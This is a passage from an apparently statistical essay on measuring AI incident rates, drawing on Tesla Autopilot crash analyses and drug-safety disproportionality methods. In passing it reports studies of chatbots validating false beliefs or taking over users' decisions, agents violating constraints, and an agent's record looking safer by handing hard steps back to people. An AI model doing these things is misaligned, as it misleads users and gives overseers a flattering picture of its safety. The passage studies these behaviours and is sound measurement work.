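| One reading before, another some time after | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
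| Only a reading some time after | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| No reading from either side | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |

The table omits 135 cars with other gaps in their data. For the 14,260 cars with only a later reading, NHTSA counted 15 crashes before Autosteer but no miles. For the 8,881 cars with two separate readings, it left out the miles driven between them, about 59 million, which is 2.6 times as many as it counted before installation for the same cars. Leaving out miles makes a crash rate too high, and most of the omissions inflated the rate before Autosteer.

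The 59 million miles alone can reverse the result. If the cars drove all of them before installation, the crash rate rose from 0.70 to 0.81. If they drove all of them afterward, the rate fell by 51%. If the miles were split evenly, it fell by 21%, but that figure still leaves out the unknown earlier mileage of the 14,260 cars.

Mileage is complete only for the 5,714 cars with exact readings. Among them, the rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 deployments per million miles. This does not establish that Autosteer was dangerous, because these cars made up 13% of the total and had few crashes. The 95% range for the increase, which accounts only for chance, runs from about 4% to about 140%.

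Quality Control Systems Corp. also doubted the subset because, in its statistical model, cars that drove more miles were less likely to crash. This suggests that the data might be inaccurate, although cars may also have driven less because they were off the road for repairs after a crash. The comparison also leaves out any car scrapped before it could receive Autosteer. Both analyses cover all driving, whether or not Autosteer was on, and neither adjusts for road type or the driver's age.

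According to Quality Control Systems Corp., NHTSA had begun to call its own assessment "cursory" by May 2018. After the re-analysis appeared, the agency told Autocar that it was reviewing the report. The published data still don't include the mileage that would settle the question.

A developer could easily repeat this mistake with AI logs. Suppose it keeps complaints for years but deletes session logs after 30 days. An analyst comparing an old version with a new one will then have complaints about the old version from periods whose session logs are gone. Dividing all the complaints by the use recorded in the surviving logs would make the old version look more dangerous than it was and the new one look like an improvement.

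### Substitutes for usage figures

Where no usage figures exist, analysts sometimes divide by a quantity they hope rises and falls with use. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used GitHub stars, which users of the code-sharing site give to software projects to bookmark them. They added up the stars of eight major deepfake tools, with each star losing half its weight every 24 months to account for people who stop using a tool.

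A star shows only that somebody took an interest in the software, not whether they installed it, how many videos they made or how many people saw those videos. Star counts also leave out commercial services that don't share their code. Publicity may attract stars from people who never use a tool, which would inflate the exposure figure and make deepfakes look less dangerous than they are.

After adjusting for stars and media attention, Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed higher. The result held when they changed the half-life of the stars' weight to 6 or 12 months, so it depends little on how fast stars lose weight. But this test can't show that stars track use. The team accepts this limit and interprets the results as reporting relative to the availability of tools, not as risk per use.

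Population figures are more reliable but often less useful. Mengesha and colleagues had no count of the people whom fraudsters had targeted, so they could classify the trend in voice-clone fraud only by dividing by a broad population, which they call a weak denominator. Populations change so little from one year to the next that dividing by them barely changes a trend.

Incident counts exist for cyberattacks on large financial firms, but they mostly cover attacks that succeeded. In data from the telecoms company Verizon, about 87% of recorded incidents at such firms were confirmed breaches in one year and 96% in the next. Mengesha and colleagues attribute this to reporting, since firms probably deal with failed attacks internally rather than report them. Dividing breaches by recorded incidents would therefore make nearly every attack look successful, however good the firms' defences were.

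Insurers want better figures because they need to set prices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI usage and plots the ratio over time. Such an index combines several imperfect series into one measure of growth. The ratio can suggest whether incidents are growing faster than use, but it isn't a rate per session or per action, so an insurer can't multiply it by a customer's sessions to find the expected number of losses.

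Trout and colleagues also test how much their results change when they leave out one or two components. This would expose a conclusion that depends on a single odd series, but not an error that all the series share. Such an error is quite possible here. They report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. If people respond by handing over longer tasks, each user and each session will cover more autonomous work. An index built from user counts would miss that growth, so the ratio of incidents to measured usage would rise even if agents made no more mistakes per hour.

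Spending is also an imperfect measure of use, because it can grow when customers use more or when they pay more for the same use. Trout and colleagues report that companies' spending on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, grew by more than 300% in 2025. Usage logs would serve insurers better, and Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers work with model providers to track their customers' use. Three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so agreements with all three would cover most of the market.

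### What zero reports can show

A new version may have no reports, particularly in its first weeks. If usage figures exist, analysts can still calculate the highest hazard rate at which zero reports would not be surprising.

Let *p* be the chance of harm in one session and *n* the number of sessions. If the sessions are independent, the chance of no harm in any of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance drops to 5% when *np* is about 3. Any hazard above 3/*n* would therefore have produced at least one event with a probability of more than 95%, which gives the "rule of three":

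**upper 95% bound on the hazard rate = 3 ÷ number of sessions.**

Observing no events in 1 million sessions gives an upper bound of 3 per million on the event rate, assuming somebody would have noticed every event. If each event has a one-in-ten chance of being detected, a million sessions provide as much information as 100,000 fully monitored ones, and the bound rises to 30 per million. At 94% under-reporting, the median rate for side effects in medicine, it would be 50 per million. To claim fewer than one event per million sessions, a developer would need 3 million sessions without an event with perfect detection, or 30 million without a report if people detect a tenth of events.

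Sessions are often not independent either. Suppose the million sessions come from 20,000 people with 50 sessions each, and the harm depends entirely on who the user is. Fifty safe sessions with one person then provide no more evidence than one. The data contain only 20,000 independent trials, so the bound is 150 per million users.

Pooling versions can mislead in a similar way. If 950,000 of the sessions ran on the old version and 50,000 on the new one, the bound for the new version is 60 per million if every incident is detected and 600 per million if only one in ten is. The pooled bound of 3 per million applies to the new version only if that version is no more dangerous than the old one, which is usually what the developer is trying to find out.

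The calculation also needs a detection rate above zero. If nobody has looked for a harm and users cannot recognise it, zero reports place no upper limit on how often it happens, regardless of the number of sessions.

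## Why comparisons between versions mislead, and what stratifying can fix

Suppose a developer detects every incident, logs every session and knows which version handled each one. Its hazard rates for the two versions are then correct, but the version with the lower rate may still be more dangerous, because the two versions' sessions differ in much more than the model.

Versions may have different users, as in the earlier example of a version that business customers received first, and people with harder problems may seek out the version with the best reputation. Some products contain a router, software that sends difficult requests to a stronger model and easy ones to a cheaper one, so the stronger model handles more of the conversations in which something can go wrong. Versions also run in different products, with different system prompts, safeguards and tools. An agent that can edit a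 customer's database can do damage there that a chatbot can't. Finally, versions are in use at different times, and what people ask changes from month to month with exams, elections and new scams.

The type of user, the task and the date are confounders. System prompts, safeguards and tools are a separate problem because a developer may change them along with the model, in which case the data show only the combined effect.

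### A safer version with a worse record

Suppose the developer sorts sessions into two strata, ordinary and high-risk, where high-risk sessions concern subjects such as medication or self-harm.

| Sessions | Share of A's sessions | A's incidents per 10,000 | Share of B's sessions | B's incidents per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 1 | 50% | 0.8 |
| High-risk | 10% | 20 | 50% | 16 |
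| All | 100% | 2.9 | 100% | 8.4 |

Version B's incident rate is 20% lower than version A's in both ordinary and high-risk sessions, yet its overall rate is 2.9 times as high. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because the incident rate under either version is 20 times as high in high-risk sessions as in ordinary ones, and B handles far more high-risk sessions. Collecting more sessions with the same mix would not change the two overall rates.

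The usual remedy is standardisation. The analyst picks one mix of sessions and calculates what each version's overall rate would be with that mix:

**standardised rate = sum over strata of (stratum's share of the chosen mix × version's rate in that stratum).**

With A's mix, B's rate would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.32 per 10,000, 20% below A's 2.9. With B's mix, A's rate would be 10.5 and B's 8.4, again 20% lower.

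The two mixes give the same answer only because B improves on A by the same proportion in both strata. Suppose instead that B has 0.5 incidents per 10,000 ordinary sessions and 24 per 10,000 high-risk ones, so its rate is half of A's for most people but 20% higher for those at most risk. With A's mix, the overall rates are nearly equal, at 2.85 for B and 2.9 for A. With B's mix, they are 12.25 and 10.5, so B looks 17% worse. Both calculations are correct, but for different populations. A developer deciding whether to move A's current users to B should use A's mix. It should also check the rates in each stratum, because the nearly equal overall rates hide the increase in incidents among the people most likely to be hurt.

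### Road type and the Autopilot figures

From 2018, for example, Tesla published quarterly figures for the miles driven per crash, separately for cars with Autopilot engaged and for cars using only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, analysed the eleven quarters from July 2018 to March 2021. On average, cars with Autopilot engaged had 43% fewer crashes per mile than cars using only active safety features.

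But drivers mostly use Autopilot on freeways, where crashes are less common. Goodall took the mix of road types from a study of 28 cars driven about 323,000 miles, largely around Boston. Of those cars, 25 were Teslas with Autopilot. In that study, roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more accounted for 93% of the miles driven on Autopilot and 30% of the miles driven with active safety features only.

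Tesla didn't publish crashes by road type, so Goodall couldn't standardise directly. He borrowed a ratio from a national study of 3,500 drivers, who had 386 fairly serious crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 elsewhere, or 2.01 times as many. He assumed that the same ratio held for Teslas. In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot's overall rate was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. With 93% of those miles on freeways, the ratio implies rates of about 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere. Weighting these by the national study's mix of 28% freeway and 72% other roads gives 38.6. The same steps barely change the rate without Autopilot, which goes from 48.8 to 49.5. After the adjustment, the crash rate that quarter is 22% lower with Autopilot than without it, compared with 51% lower before.

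Adjustment reduces Autopilot's average advantage over all eleven quarters from 43% to 10%. The adjusted figures range from 32% fewer crashes with Autopilot in one quarter to 9% more in another.

The 10% depends heavily on the ratio Goodall took from the national study. Tesla counted only crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed, and its cars had about 49 of these per 100 million miles without Autopilot. Goodall's ratio is based on a much broader category of crashes, which occurred 668 times per 100 million miles in the national study. He chose it because Tesla said its definition covered nearly any crash at 12 mph or above. For airbag deployments alone, the national study found 29 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 26 elsewhere. Had he used those figures, Autopilot's advantage would have been about 47%, slightly larger than before any adjustment. But the airbag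 figures are based on only about nine crashes, so they are a poor basis for any adjustment. Road type probably explains much of the gap, but Tesla would have to publish crashes and miles by road type to show how much.

Goodall also adjusted the crash rates for age. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed US drivers, and drivers under 25 crash most often. Weighting the rates to match the national age mix raised them by about 11%. But he had only one set of ages for Tesla owners, so he applied it to driving both with and without Autopilot. This raised both rates by the same proportion and left the comparison between them unchanged. The adjustment would matter in a comparison with other cars, which Goodall could not make because Tesla's definition of a crash was too unclear.

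Other differences remain within each road type. Drivers often switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, when crashes are more likely. Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was active within five seconds of the impact, but this includes only some of these cases. An AI agent's safety record would similarly look better if the agent handed the hardest step of a task back to a person.

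Tesla has since revised its figures, and Goodall discusses the change in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023). Waymo has built a better basis for comparison for its own robotaxis. Its researchers Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) used police-reported crashes and mileage from four states to calculate separate human crash rates for freeways and surface streets, so a comparison doesn't require a ratio from another study.

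### Choosing the strata

Road type is a reasonable stratum because the driver is already on the freeway before engaging Autopilot. An analyst can stratify on anything settled before the version could affect it. For a chatbot, this includes the type of task at the start of the session, the user's country and account type, and the week. When a router scores each request for difficulty before choosing a model, the analyst can also use that score if it was logged. Stratifying can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

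Conversation length is different because the model influences it. Suppose versions A and B have identical users with identical problems, but B asks more follow-up questions, so its conversations run longer.

| Conversations | Share under A | A's incidents per 10,000 | Share under B | B's incidents per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 2 | 60% | 2 |
| Long | 10% | 20 | 40% | 20 |
| All | 100% | 3.8 | 100% | 9.2 |

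Within each conversation length, the versions look equally safe. Yet moving everyone from A to B would multiply the number of incidents by 2.4, because B turns short conversations into long ones. Here the overall rates are the right comparison, because stratifying by length hides this increase. The table has the same form as the one for ordinary and high-risk sessions, so an analyst can't choose between overall and stratified rates from the numbers alone. The analyst also has to know whether the model could have changed the variable used to stratify.

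Conversation length depends on both the model and the user, since people with serious problems tend to talk for longer. To adjust for the user's influence, a developer could stratify by how long each person's conversations were before version B came out. It could also ask a narrower question, such as whether B's individual messages are safer, as long as it doesn't present the answer as B's overall effect on users.

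Even the task at the start of a session can partly depend on the model. Someone who got good advice from version B about a headache may come back with a question about chest pain. Stratifying by task would then give a fair comparison for each type of question, but it would leave out any harm that B causes by encouraging people to rely on it for more serious questions.

### Newer versions of ChatGPT and health advice

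Conversation length matters in a recent comparison of real health conversations. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) used a crowdwork platform to recruit 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and paid them to donate their chat histories, which included 15,555 health conversations. A language model from Google scored ChatGPT's replies from 1 (least safe) to 7, and the researchers classed a conversation as high-risk if any reply scored 3 or below.

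Among the 14,420 conversations that each used only one major model, the high-risk share rose at each step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 in all four countries. It then fell with GPT-5.2, though unevenly.

| High-risk share | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

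Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the order of the models stayed the same after they adjusted for country and for the type of health question. It also held among the 240 people who took health questions to both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, where the high-risk shares were 19.0% and 27.8% respectively. Comparing people with themselves is a strong form of stratifying because it removes every difference between users that stays constant, including unmeasured ones.

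Comparing the same person's use of different versions doesn't remove changes over time. The person may have been sicker, or more willing to share details, when using GPT-5.1. Almost everyone used the newer model later, so Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could not fully separate the model's effects from those of time.

A conversation's score is that of its worst reply, so longer conversations are more likely to count as high-risk. If each reply independently had a 3% chance of scoring 3 or below, a conversation with five replies would have a 14% chance of being high-risk, and one with ten replies a 26% chance. Newer models could therefore have a higher share of high-risk conversations because their conversations are longer, even if their individual replies are no worse. The study suggests this as one explanation.

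The smaller "mini" models did worse than the full-size ones. GPT-5-mini's high-risk share was 30.1–40.6%, depending on the country, compared with 19.0–24.3% for GPT-5. The people who use mini models are not a random sample, so some of that gap may come from differences between the users.

Sorting conversations by subject also leaves large differences in health between users. When the Google model was given what each user had revealed in earlier conversations, it rated as high-risk about a quarter of the conversations it had previously rated low-risk. The largest increase was in fitness advice, which is harmless for most people but dangerous for someone recovering from abdominal surgery. If a new version attracted more users with chronic illnesses, someone comparing versions within "fitness" would still blame the model for the difference.

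The study claims only that risk did not decline as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT. That fairly describes these conversations, but it doesn't show that the same people would have been safer using GPT-3.5. Running identical inputs on both versions avoids differences in users and dates, and newer models aren't always safer in those tests either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) ran old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model had a lower violation rate in five families and a higher one in four.

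### The rise in disempowering conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty with Anthropic's own data. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which Claude might lead a user to believe something false, or the user hands over moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. Examples include confirming a user's belief in a government plot and writing every message a user sends to a romantic partner. Anthropic's models classified the conversations and rated their severity.

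In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the rate of moderate or severe potential was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for healthcare, and under 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how much of Claude's use is programming. If the rate were 8% for relationships and 1% for everything else, the same model would average 1.7% in a product where 10% of conversations were about relationships, and 3.8% in one where 40% were.

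To study the trend, the team needed older conversations. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, but keeps them longer if a user has clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The team classified 563,612 of these rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, about 43,000 a month except in the last, incomplete month. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most steeply from around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

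Sharma and colleagues do not blame the new models for the rising rate. They first checked whether the mix of subjects had changed. The six subjects with the highest rates made up a growing share of the sample, while software development's share shrank. But the rate also rose within the high-risk subjects, so the change in subjects can't explain the whole trend. It could still explain more than the comparison suggests, because the categories are broad. "Personal relationships" covers both the wording of a birthday message and the decision to leave a husband, and a shift from one to the other would look like a change in Claude.

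The users may have changed too. Signs of vulnerability, such as acute distress or isolation, increased more than any other risk factor the team tracked. The team could not tell whether more vulnerable people had started leaving ratings, users had become more willing to talk about their distress, or users were in greater distress, which it considers unlikely. Stratifying by vulnerability wouldn't settle this, because a warmer model may encourage people to disclose more. Signs of vulnerability would then be partly an effect of the version, like conversation length.

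Comparisons between versions can also mislead because the mix of rated conversations changes. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people click thumbs down to complain about broken code, so disempowering conversations could become a larger share of the rated sample without becoming more common in actual use. The share of ratings that were thumbs up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. If the disempowerment rate had stayed constant among liked conversations and among disliked ones, this shift could have raised the sample's overall rate by at most 11% of its starting value. Any larger increase must come from changes within those groups, which may still include changes in who leaves ratings.

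Sharma and colleagues also note that the rise took several months, whereas a new model alone should cause a sudden jump. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because users may have switched to the new models gradually. A better test would compare old and new models within the same month, subject and type of user. Even then, people who stay with an old model may differ from those who switch.

### When the strata become too small

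Every variable added to the comparison divides the data further. Five types of user, ten tasks, four products, three safeguard settings and twelve months make 7,200 strata. A developer with 100 incidents would have none in at least 7,100 of them, and a difference between versions in any one stratum would mostly reflect chance.

The GPT-5.2 results in the ChatGPT study are an example of this, with between 30 and 282 conversations per country. In a group of 30, an observed high-risk share of 10% means three conversations, and the true share could plausibly be from about 2% to 27%. The apparent improvement in some countries could be real, but the smallest groups have too few conversations to establish it.

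Some strata may contain no sessions for one of the versions. If a router sends every question about medication to version B, nobody can observe how A would have handled those questions in the same period. The analyst can limit the comparison to strata that both versions served, or assume that A's behaviour elsewhere carries over to the missing strata. Statistical models often rely on that assumption to produce an estimate, without warning the analyst.

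Merging small strata gives more stable estimates but can bring back the confounding. Partial pooling is a compromise. A hierarchical model treats the rates in different strata as related, and moves each stratum's rate toward the average by an amount that depends on how much data the stratum has. In a simple version,

**estimated rate = (incidents in the stratum + m × average rate) ÷ (sessions in the stratum + m).**

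Here *m* is the weight given to the average, measured in sessions. The model estimates *m* from the data. If the strata differ greatly, *m* is small and each stratum's estimate stays close to its own rate. Suppose the average is 10 incidents per 10,000 sessions and *m* is 2,000.

| Stratum | Sessions | Incidents | Raw rate per 10,000 | Partially pooled rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 500 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
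| Tax | 500 | 2 | 40 | 16 |
| Medication | 50,000 | 200 | 40 | 39 |

Tax and medication have the same raw rate, but tax's two incidents in 500 sessions could easily be bad luck, so its estimate falls a long way, while the medication estimate hardly moves. Travel gets an estimate above zero, which is more believable than a rate of exactly zero.

This works well when the analyst has no reason to expect one stratum to be worse than another, but it can be dangerous otherwise. If the 500 sessions came from teenagers in distress, pulling their rate toward an average drawn mostly from sessions about travel plans and spreadsheets could hide a serious problem. The analyst should pool them with similar strata, such as adults in distress. The analyst could also pool the ratio of the two versions' incident rates instead of the rates themselves, since B may be about 20% safer for both groups even if teenagers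 have far more incidents.

### One label, several systems

All of these methods assume that "version B" refers to one system, which was not true of GPT-4o or Grok in spring 2025. A company can change the model, system prompt, safety filters, routing or tools behind a name without changing the name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how nine companies that sell access to their own models disclose such changes. Over nineteen months, DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten releases documented in its release notes. An incident report that gives only that name doesn't show which release was involved.

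Companies give dated names to fixed copies of their models, known as snapshots, but only two of the nine publish a central list of which snapshot each general name refers to. Seven of the companies also run a chatbot, and none discloses which snapshot its chatbot uses. So even if a user reports the model's name and the time of an incident, an outsider may be unable to identify the system. The host can also matter, because Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own developer service does not, even when both run the same GPT-5 model. Abraham and Bucknall examined only what outsiders can see, so the companies may well have better internal records.

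Suppose version A has 8 incidents per 10,000 sessions throughout. Version B launches with a weak safety filter and has 12 per 10,000 in its first month. The developer then quietly strengthens the filter, and B has 4 per 10,000 in its second month. If B handles the same number of sessions in both months, its average is also 8, and the two versions look equally safe, even though B's rate was 50% higher than A's in the first month and 50% lower in the second. If B's use doubled in the second month, its average would be 6.7, and it would look safer than A only because more of its sessions came after the change.

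To claim that B causes fewer incidents than A is to compare what would happen if the same sessions ran on each. When the name B covers two systems, that comparison has no single answer. An analyst can still compare the products as the developer ran them over those two months, which may be what a regulator wants to know. But the result doesn't show whether the underlying model is safer, and it predicts third-month incidents poorly.

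If the developer logged when the filter changed, the analyst can treat B as two versions and compare each with A in the same month. But if the developer introduced B's model and a new filter for everyone on the same day, every session has both changes or neither, and stratifying cannot separate their effects. The developer could have avoided this by introducing them at different times or by giving some users only one of them.

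## Methods that need no usage figures

Drug regulators have long had to judge reports without knowing how many people took a drug unharmed. They can still use disproportionality analysis, which checks whether a kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, trace the first published attempt to 1992, when Bruno Stricker studied the antibiotic cefaclor and serum sickness, an allergic reaction. The same calculation works for any database that records the product and the kind of harm.

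### The two-by-two table

Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about a company's chatbot. The analyst sorts them by version and by harm.

| | Self-harm reports | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version B | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Remaining versions | 60 | 740 | 800 |

Two measures summarise the table. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares the ratio of self-harm reports to other reports:

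**ROR = (40 ÷ 160) ÷ (60 ÷ 740) = 3.1.**

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the shares of all reports that concern self-harm:

**PRR = (40 ÷ 200) ÷ (60 ÷ 800) = 20% ÷ 7.5% = 2.7.**

To allow for chance, the analyst takes the natural logarithm of the ROR, adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(1/40 + 1/160 + 1/60 + 1/740), and exponentiates both results. This gives a 95% interval of about 2.0 to 4.8.

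*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual thresholds. For the ROR, analysts commonly require at least three reports and an interval entirely above 1. Version B easily meets both. Specialists call such a result a "signal of disproportionate reporting", and Cutroneo and colleagues insist on the full name because the result describes the reports and does not measure the risk of harm.

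### What cancels and what remains

Each count in the table is the product of exposure, hazard rate and reporting probability. Write *E* for exposure, *h* for the hazard rate of self-harm and *r* for its reporting probability, and use *h′* and *r′* for the other harms. The expected counts are:

| | Self-harm reports | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Version B | E_B × h_B × r_B | E_B × h′_B × r′_B |
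| Remaining versions | E_R × h_R × r_R | E_R × h′_R × r′_R |

Dividing B's first count by its second removes E_B, and the same division removes E_R from the other row. This leaves

**ROR = [(h_B ÷ h_R) × (r_B ÷ r_R)] ÷ [(h′_B ÷ h′_R) × (r′_B ÷ r′_R)].**

Exposure also cancels from the PRR, because it multiplies both a version's self-harm reports and its total reports. Some differences in reporting cancel too. If version B has a new "report a problem" button that triples the probability of reporting for every kind of harm, its reports per session triple but its ROR stays the same.

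But the first bracket contains the hazard ratio that the analyst wants, multiplied by a reporting ratio, and the second contains the same two ratios for all other harms. Suppose version B had produced 480 other reports instead of 160, many of them about invented citations. The ROR would be (40 × 740) ÷ (480 × 60), or 1.03, which is too low to count as a signal. If the developer then fixed most of the citation faults and the other reports fell to 160, the ROR would rise to 3.1, producing a self-harm signal even though version B still had 40 self-harm reports.

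A version that doubles the hazard of every harm has the same reporting odds ratio (ROR) as one that changes nothing. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore warn against treating a missing signal as evidence of safety, or an unusually low ratio as evidence that a drug protects people.

They also advise against using these measures to compare the safety of different drugs. Such a comparison would require evidence that the drugs have equal overall reporting rates and that no harm is more likely to be reported for one than for another. Comparing two versions of a chatbot would require similar evidence, and the differences between their users would remain.

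### Other reports as controls

Rothman, Lanes and Sacks (2004) argued in *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* that the ROR can estimate relative risk if the analyst treats the database as source data for a case-control study. Relative risk is how many times as likely a harm is with the drug as without it. In a case-control study, researchers compare people who have a disease with controls who don't, and ask how many in each group took the drug. The controls show how common the drug is in the population that produced the cases. In a report database, reports of other harms must serve as the controls.

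If version B changes neither the hazard of the other harms nor their chance of being reported, the second bracket equals 1, and reports of those harms split between the versions in the same proportion as use. If self-harm is also equally likely to be reported for each version, the ROR equals the hazard ratio.

The PRR understates the hazard even under those conditions. If version B had 160 other reports and were no more dangerous than the rest, it would have about 13 self-harm reports. A tenfold hazard would produce 130. The ROR would then be 10, but the PRR would be only about 6, because it divides by the total number of reports for version B, which includes the extra self-harm reports.

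Rothman and colleagues saw much of the benefit in having to decide which reports belong among the controls. For a chatbot, billing errors and failed log-ins would make better controls than invented citations, because they increase with use but the model is unlikely to cause them. Road-safety analysts choose control crash types on the same principle. Even good controls don't fully correct for differences in how incidents are reported. Customers report a failed log-in to the company, while a suicide may become public through a lawsuit, so a change in press coverage can affect the number of reports of one without affecting the other.

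Waller, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2004) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The reporting odds ratio versus the proportional reporting ratio*, whose full title ends with "deuce", the tennis term for a tied score.

Specialists still disagree about what kind of method disproportionality analysis is. Fusaroli and colleagues call it a study design, but use the name "case/non-case" to distinguish it from case-control studies, which use different data and have different biases. Hammad, Naylor and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, don't consider it a study design at all. They see it as a tool for deciding what to investigate. They work for the drug company Takeda, which has an interest in how people treat such signals, but their objection has substance, because nobody assembled the "non-cases" as a comparison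 group and the analysis lacks predefined exposures and control of confounders. Rothman and colleagues are right that the ROR can equal the relative risk, but the table of reports isn't enough to tell whether the necessary conditions hold, so Hammad and colleagues' reading is safer in practice.

### Small counts and shrinkage

AI incident databases often have very few reports of a given harm. For example, Mengesha and colleagues found two AIID entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2024.

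With numbers like these, duplicate reports of a single case can change the result. Suppose a version has three self-harm reports and 20 others, while the remaining versions still have 60 self-harm reports and 740 others. The ROR is 1.9, with an interval from 0.5 to 6.4. If two newspapers cover one of the three cases and their articles are added as separate reports, the version's self-harm count rises to five. The ROR rises to 3.1 and the lower end of its interval to 1.1, so the version now has a signal.

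Shrinkage reduces this instability by pulling ratios based on few reports toward 1, much as partial pooling does for small strata. It compares the observed number of reports with the number expected if version and harm were unrelated. In the main example, version B has 20% of all reports and there are 100 self-harm reports, so 20 self-harm reports about version B would be expected. The observed number is 40, which gives a ratio of 2. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio, called the information component, is 1. A simple form of shrinkage adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count before dividing.

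| Observed reports | Expected reports | Raw ratio | Ratio after adding 0.5 to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 20 | 18.3 |

Shrinkage removes most of the ratio based on a single report but very little of the ratio based on a hundred. A more elaborate method, the multi-item gamma-Poisson shrinker, uses the data to estimate how much to shrink the ratios and produces a measure called the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM).

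The choice of method can change which drugs are flagged. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for diabetes insipidus in FAERS*, searched the US regulator's database for drugs linked to a rare disorder of water balance. Of the 50 drugs with the most reports of it, 47 had a signal by the ordinary ROR, 40 by the information component and 32 by the EBGM. Shrinkage does not explain the whole drop, because the usual threshold for the EBGM requires the lower limit to reach 2 instead of 1. When they tested the same 50 drugs in Japan's smaller database, only eight had a signal by the ordinary ROR.

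Shrinkage protects against chance in small counts, but not against testing too many combinations. With 20 versions and 30 kinds of harm, an analyst has 600 combinations to test. If each has a 2.5% chance of producing an interval entirely above 1, about 15 signals will appear even if no version differs from any other. Shrinkage also doesn't correct bias. If publicity produced the hundred reports in the last row of the table, the ratio of 18.3 would be just as wrong as the ratio of 20.

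### Masking, publicity and the choice of comparison

A harm's share of a product's reports looks high or low only in relation to the rest of the database, so one extreme product can hide a problem in another, which is called masking. Suppose version B has 10 self-harm reports and 190 others, and the rest of the database again has 60 and 740. The ROR is 0.65, which looks reassuring. But 50 of those 60 self-harm reports concern a single companion chatbot, which also has 50 other reports. Without that chatbot, the rest of the database has 10 and 690, and version B's ROR rises to 3.6, with an interval from about 1.5 to 8.9. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis after removing all reports about the product suspected of masking, not just those of the harm in question.

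Publicity can affect the ROR by changing the reporting probability. If a lawsuit makes relatives twice as likely to report self-harm by users of version B, and nothing else changes, the expected ROR doubles. Publicity about one product can also increase reports about similar products. After the withdrawal of cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that caused muscle breakdown, reports of the same injury increased for other drugs in its class. A new product may also attract extra reports because it is new. The "Weber effect" is a peak in reporting during a drug's first 18 months on the market, although Cutroneo and colleagues caution that it doesn't occur with every drug.

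An analyst can calculate the ratio for each month and check whether it jumped after a headline. Abraham and colleagues include Google search interest in their model of AI incidents to separate surges of attention from changes in risk. If people search for a harm because it has become more common, this adjustment could remove part of a real increase.

The choice of comparison products also matters because their users may differ. People who use a chatbot designed for emotional support are more likely to be in distress, so reports about it would include more self-harm even if its answers were excellent. Medical researchers call this confounding by indication. Hammad and colleagues give the example of SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs. Early analyses linked them to acute kidney injury, which people with diabetes are already prone to. The signal disappeared when researchers compared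 them with other drugs for people with diabetes, and later studies suggested that SGLT2 inhibitors may protect the kidneys.

But a narrow comparison can hide a real harm. Many cancer drugs damage the heart, so a new one that also does may look normal beside them. Similarly, if all companion chatbots encouraged dependence, an analyst who compared them only with each other would find nothing unusual. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend starting with the full database and using restricted comparisons as a check.

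### What became of the drug signals

Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, looked for later tests of suspected new side effects that researchers had published after disproportionality analyses. They found no study that confirmed any of the 56 suspected effects, which involved 24 drugs. A later cohort study of one of them, miscarriage with antiviral drugs, found no association.

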